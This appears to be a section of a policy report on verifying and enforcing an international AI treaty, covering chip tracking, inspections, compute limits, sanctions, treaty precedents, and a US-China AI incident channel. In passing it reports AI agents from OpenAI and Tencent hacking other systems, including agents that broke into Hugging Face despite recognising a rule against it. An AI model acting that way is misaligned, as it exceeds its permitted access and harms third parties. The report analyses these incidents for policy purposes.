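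A related complaint is that China would sign and then cheat. The Dossier compares an AI agreement to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early cuts in emissions while China's could keep rising until about 2030. The comparison does not fit MIRI's draft, which sets the same training limits for every state. Scher and colleagues also make verification a central part of the plan because the parties distrust one another. The Dossier anticipates this and argues that nobody could check a secret project in a country as large as China. Whether that is true depends on how well outsiders can track chips.

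The most common objection to slowing down AI development is that it means losing the race. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* (Lee, 2026) describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would suffer if AI became uncontrollable but neither wants to slow down first. Lee cites an estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, so China could quickly take the lead if the US paused.

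This is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker argument against an agreement that binds both sides. Lee thinks there is an opening for such an agreement because the Chinese government cares about social stability as well as catching up. An AI system that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation would threaten that stability. China has also recently published a new version of its AI safety framework. According to Trager, the Chinese company Tencent is among those that have found their own agents hacking other systems, so China already faces this danger at home. Lee also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons before they began cooperating to control them.

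Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to be able to slow AI development while keeping democracies ahead of China throughout. Kumari describes his plan as starting with outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination. This order would produce results sooner than a worldwide treaty, but it gives China a reason to see the early stages as an alliance against it and to refuse to join the last one.

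Lee also suspects that some calls for restraint come from dominant companies that want to protect their positions. MIRI's draft would protect them, whatever its purpose. Companies that had trained large models before the treaty could keep selling them, while newcomers could not legally train comparable ones. Poorer countries would face the same barrier, which conflicts with the leaders' call for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries. A treaty could reduce the unfairness by making existing models available to everyone on equal terms, but the agency would then also be regulating prices and access.

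Finally, a limit would delay good uses along with bad ones. The Dossier asks whether a patient with advanced cancer should lose a treatment because a committee objected to the pace of AI. MIRI's draft partly answers this by exempting medical technology, which could allow training above the limit under the agency's supervision. The exemption would help a specialised model that studies proteins, but it would help much less if the best medical discoveries came from the general-purpose models that the treaty exists to prevent.

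## How would a treaty be verified and enforced?

Inspectors could probably find a large secret data centre, even in a country the size of China, but they could easily miss a small one. Whether a state could cheat on an AI treaty therefore depends largely on how much computing the forbidden work needs.

A state that joins a treaty limiting AI training has to check that the other members use their declared AI chips only for permitted work and that they have no undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem this way.

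### How one state could check another

The table lists the main tools. Most of the ratings in its last column come from Baker and colleagues and from Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews 20 ways to control AI through its hardware.

| Tool | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centres | Gaps between a state's list and other evidence | Leave a site off the list | Yes |
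| Chip tracking | New chips that go missing after they leave the factory | Divert chips through other countries, or use older ones | Nearly; it needs engineering but no new science |
| On-site inspection | Extra or missing chips, and forbidden work | Keep inspectors away from the real site | Yes, but it takes many inspectors |
| Power and network monitoring | Heavy use that the declared work doesn't explain | Mix AI with other computing, or spread it over many sites | Power meters yes, for rough checks; network devices no |
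| Chips that report their own use | The number of operations and the kind of work | Tamper with the chips | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and false records | Use a few loyal staff and threaten the rest | Yes, but nobody knows how reliable they are |

Each member of the treaty would declare its data centres and the chips in them, and the others would check the declaration against satellite images, sales records and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that, without any declarations, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

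New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories produce the central part of all these chips. Inspectors there could record every chip and track it to a declared data centre.

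After delivery, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the answer, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using these checks first to enforce American export controls, which would test them before a treaty relied on them.

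Inspectors can also monitor the entrances of a data centre. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of entrances as feasible in less than two years and cites START, the American and Soviet nuclear treaty, as a precedent. Cameras inside would show whether anyone added, removed or altered chips. To check an undeclared site, a member could demand a challenge inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But no member requested one in that convention's first 25 years, so governments may hesitate to use this right.

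Inspections can also expose trade and military secrets, which gives honest states a reason to resist them. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would still give inspectors continuous access to declared sites. It also requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues compare this to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors on site.

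Power meters show how heavily a data centre is being used, but not for what. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the operators in that research were not trying to hide it. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise false alarms.

Inspectors could learn more from devices that copy the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as evidence of what the chips did. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the declared work and compare the results with the recorded data. If they reran 1% of the work, they would have a 63% chance of catching a state that had falsified 100 pieces of it, and 95% if it had falsified 300.

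Chips that counted their own operations would make most of these checks easier. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's internal software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so if work started now, they would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Even then, no chip would be tamper-proof, and a government laboratory could open one up and alter it. But altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, so Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering.

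Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that its usefulness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% with 200 staff but only 18% with 20. The chances would be lower in a country that punished whistleblowers harshly. If AI systems did more of the work, fewer people would know about the project.

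### What an inspector can learn by counting chips

A limit on compute is useful to inspectors because they can calculate how long a group of chips would need to break it:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a state has 1,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of one half, meaning that it achieves half its top speed in practice. Together they perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They need 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁷) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft.

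| Chips at one site | Electricity needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 5.6 hours | Yes; it would be difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 2.3 days | Usually, unless the state hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 23 days | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 7.6 months | No; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 0.016 megawatts | 4 years | No |

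At a declared site, an inspector can compare the work a company reports with the work its chips could have done. If a site with 1,000 chips reports one training run of 10²³ operations, the run should take about 2.3 days. If the power meter shows the chips ran hard for 23 days, nine-tenths of the operations are unexplained. The company may have used them legitimately, for example to run a chatbot for customers, but it would have to produce records of that work. At full speed, 1,000 chips would need at least 11.6 days to reach the limit, so an inspector who read the meters every ten days would have a chance to stop a forbidden run before it finished.

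MIRI's draft treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site, because 16 chips would need about four years to exceed the training limit.

Undeclared sites are the main weakness. Satellites find large data centres by their cooling equipment, which looks out of place on buildings of that size, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but none of the smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. On present evidence, though, a state could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in under a month at a site that satellites would probably miss.

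A higher limit is easier to check. Two other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 1,000 chips about 63 years and 100,000 chips nearly eight months. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss a site that large, but this limit would also allow much more capable models.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Better training methods weaken both the limit on training compute and the inspections that enforce it. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in a little over three years, for a training run of the same length. Its developer could then move from a site that satellites usually find to one they usually miss. Lowering the legal limit each year would keep the rule up to date, but would not help inspectors find the smaller sites.

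Developers can also add abilities without a large training run. Further training of an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so a state could train one large model in secret and copy its abilities into smaller models that appear legal.

A developer may also be able to spread one training run over many sites. If 63 groups of 16 chips worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, and each group would use roughly as much electricity as 16 homes. So far, chips at separate sites work together much less efficiently. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether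 such methods can keep up with frontier models. One of these projects exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so its network traffic looked little like that of ordinary training.

A state could instead disguise one large training run as many small ones. One analysis that Ansari cites found that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open model, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. Inspectors could detect this only by comparing records from different sites and companies.

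Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as the necessary compute shrinks. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should remain possible for longer. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the start, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the treaty, so an earlier treaty would leave fewer to find.

### Why use is harder to check than training

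Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a small group of chips can run the finished model. Its owner can copy it like any other file. Once a company has published a model's weights, no inspector can count the copies.

An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear arms treaty. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, all of which inspectors could count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that one banned Soviet missile looked the same from outside as a permitted one but carried a different warhead, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers can examine some of what happens inside a model, but not conclusively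 enough for rival governments to accept the result.

One partial solution is to limit how fast groups of chips (64 per group in Scher's example) can exchange data. Training across many groups requires them to exchange a lot of data at every step, while answering users' questions requires very little. A limit on the connections would let a company keep running its chatbot but make a large training run very slow. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this check too.

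Even if it works, such a limit shows only that the chips are running a model, not what the model is doing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trained, so a treaty that monitored only training would not have caught them.

Inspectors could check some uses of AI models. At a declared data centre, they could calculate a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, confirm that it matched a version that had passed its safety tests, and rerun a sample of the model's answers. But Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which includes running a popular chatbot and excludes most smaller uses. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages for only six days. Ansari found that nobody has produced a comprehensive plan for governing the compute used to run models, although models can now become more capable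 by reasoning for longer.

Most rules on how AI is used would be more practical to verify by checking how well each government supervises its own companies, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. These checks would identify weak regulators but provide little evidence of whether a government was breaking the rules itself.

### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. If two countries agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, an agent would refuse an official's order to shut down the other country's grid. Neither country would have to let foreigners read its orders, which could make a treaty acceptable to governments that reject intrusive monitoring.

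The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work, so it would not have covered OpenAI's. Agents would also need to interpret treaties well. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that they could apply the normal rules of international law, or that a treaty could set special rules and create a tribunal to settle disputes. The scheme could work even if it were legally unclear whether states were responsible for their agents' actions, though the paper argues that clear responsibility would strengthen it.

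An agent can recognise a rule and still break it, as many of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A government that wanted to cheat could also use a different agent with no such restriction, or divide an attack into steps that each looked harmless. Its rival would have to verify which model was running on which chips, the kind of check inspectors find hardest. Treaty-following agents would be more useful for stopping accidental breaches by states that want to comply.

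### What could happen to a state that cheats

The mildest sanction is to stop sending AI chips. One design in Ansari's review would go further by giving each chip a digital licence. When the licence expired, the chip would run at 1% of its normal speed. No such chips exist yet. Whoever issued the licences would also have enormous power over other countries' economies, though several governments could share that power if they had to agree before cutting off a chip.

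A threat to withhold chips works only against a state that still receives them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and it tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. The United States therefore has less left to withhold, and might get more from a treaty by offering chips as a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers used their chips, governments could replace some broad bans with narrower rules.

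Members could also shut a cheating state's AI products out of their markets, or impose tariffs and wider economic sanctions. These measures work best against small economies. China could retaliate strongly, for instance by reinstating its suspended ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

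The summary of Scher's 2025 talk lists destroying infrastructure among the possible responses to violators. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Bombing a data centre could look like self-defence if superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI believes, but many governments would dispute that a training run counts as an attack. The threat of force would also be least credible in the cases that mattered most. Attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, and governments could not bomb sites they had not found. A training run on 1,000 chips would probably finish before diplomats agreed on a response.

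### One treaty that worked and one that failed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that trade measures can work. It has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls, and every UN member state has joined. Countries in the treaty may not trade these chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries also received money and extra time, and industry had substitutes for the chemicals.

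The protocol also survived a serious breach. After 2012, emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, had no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's main sponsors, yet it built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in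 1992.

Large-scale AI training is more like the ozone case, because a few companies supply the essential equipment and big data centres are visible from space. Small training runs and most uses of AI are closer to the biological case, where the same laboratory can do legal or illegal work and outsiders can't tell which. AI also has no equivalent of an air sample, which any country can take without the suspect's permission. States would also have more to give up. Scher compares the CFC market at the time of the protocol, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Annual sales and market value are different measures, but AI is clearly the far bigger industry.

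### Making honesty pay more than cheating

A voluntary treaty lasts only if each member expects to gain more from keeping it than from secretly breaking it. In the economics paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a simple game to work out how much checking that requires. Two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or continue it. Each gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 point if both continue. A country that secretly continues while the other pauses gets 3.2, and the country that paused gets 0.6.

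Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1 point each. With inspections, a country that cheats might be caught in time. The other country would then start racing too, because 1 point is better than 0.6, and the cheater would also get 1. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 points on average, which equals the 2.5 points for honesty when p is about 32%. To deter cheating, inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of cases early enough.

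Catching violations early enough becomes harder over time. In Gan's example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a rival that had paused. Available compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so that time would fall to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors would have to work faster and faster, and after about 19 months the checks would cost more than a country gains from the treaty. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would also help, because each would gain more from cooperating. A limit on making new chips, which Gan does not model, would directly slow the growth in compute.

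These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the point values without evidence. In the model, deterring a cheat is easier than stopping one. At the minimum level of checking, 68% of secret attempts would still succeed. To reduce that to 10%, the two countries would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as they would be willing to pay for. This might be tolerable for a treaty about economic advantage, but it is a poor safeguard against a technology that could kill everyone.

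Harsher sanctions can drive honest states away from a treaty if inspectors make mistakes, which makes them a risky substitute for more inspections. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of honest members. On Gan's scale, a country gains 1.5 points from a treaty, so a 30-point sanction would cancel that gain on average. A treaty therefore needs accurate inspections before it can safely use severe penalties.

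### The US proposal to China on AI incidents

The United States and China are discussing a much more modest arrangement. On 20 September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

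EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent still described the channel as a plan on 10 November. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. As of late November, neither government had announced that the channel was open. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

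The channel would need a definition of "incident", and the governments would need to know about incidents. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, identifies this as the channel's main weakness. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise.

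If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, the US government could not have warned China until a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI first linked its agents to the attack. A right to ask questions might have helped sooner. China could have asked on 13 July whether an American system was responsible, and US officials could have asked every large AI company that day. Such a call could also have reassured China that the attack was not deliberate, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives as one of the main reasons for a hotline.

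A duty to answer such questions would cost little and need no foreign inspectors. The victim of an intrusion could also check the other side's answer against its own computer logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but a record of accurate answers would give the two governments some evidence about whether to trust each other with larger commitments.
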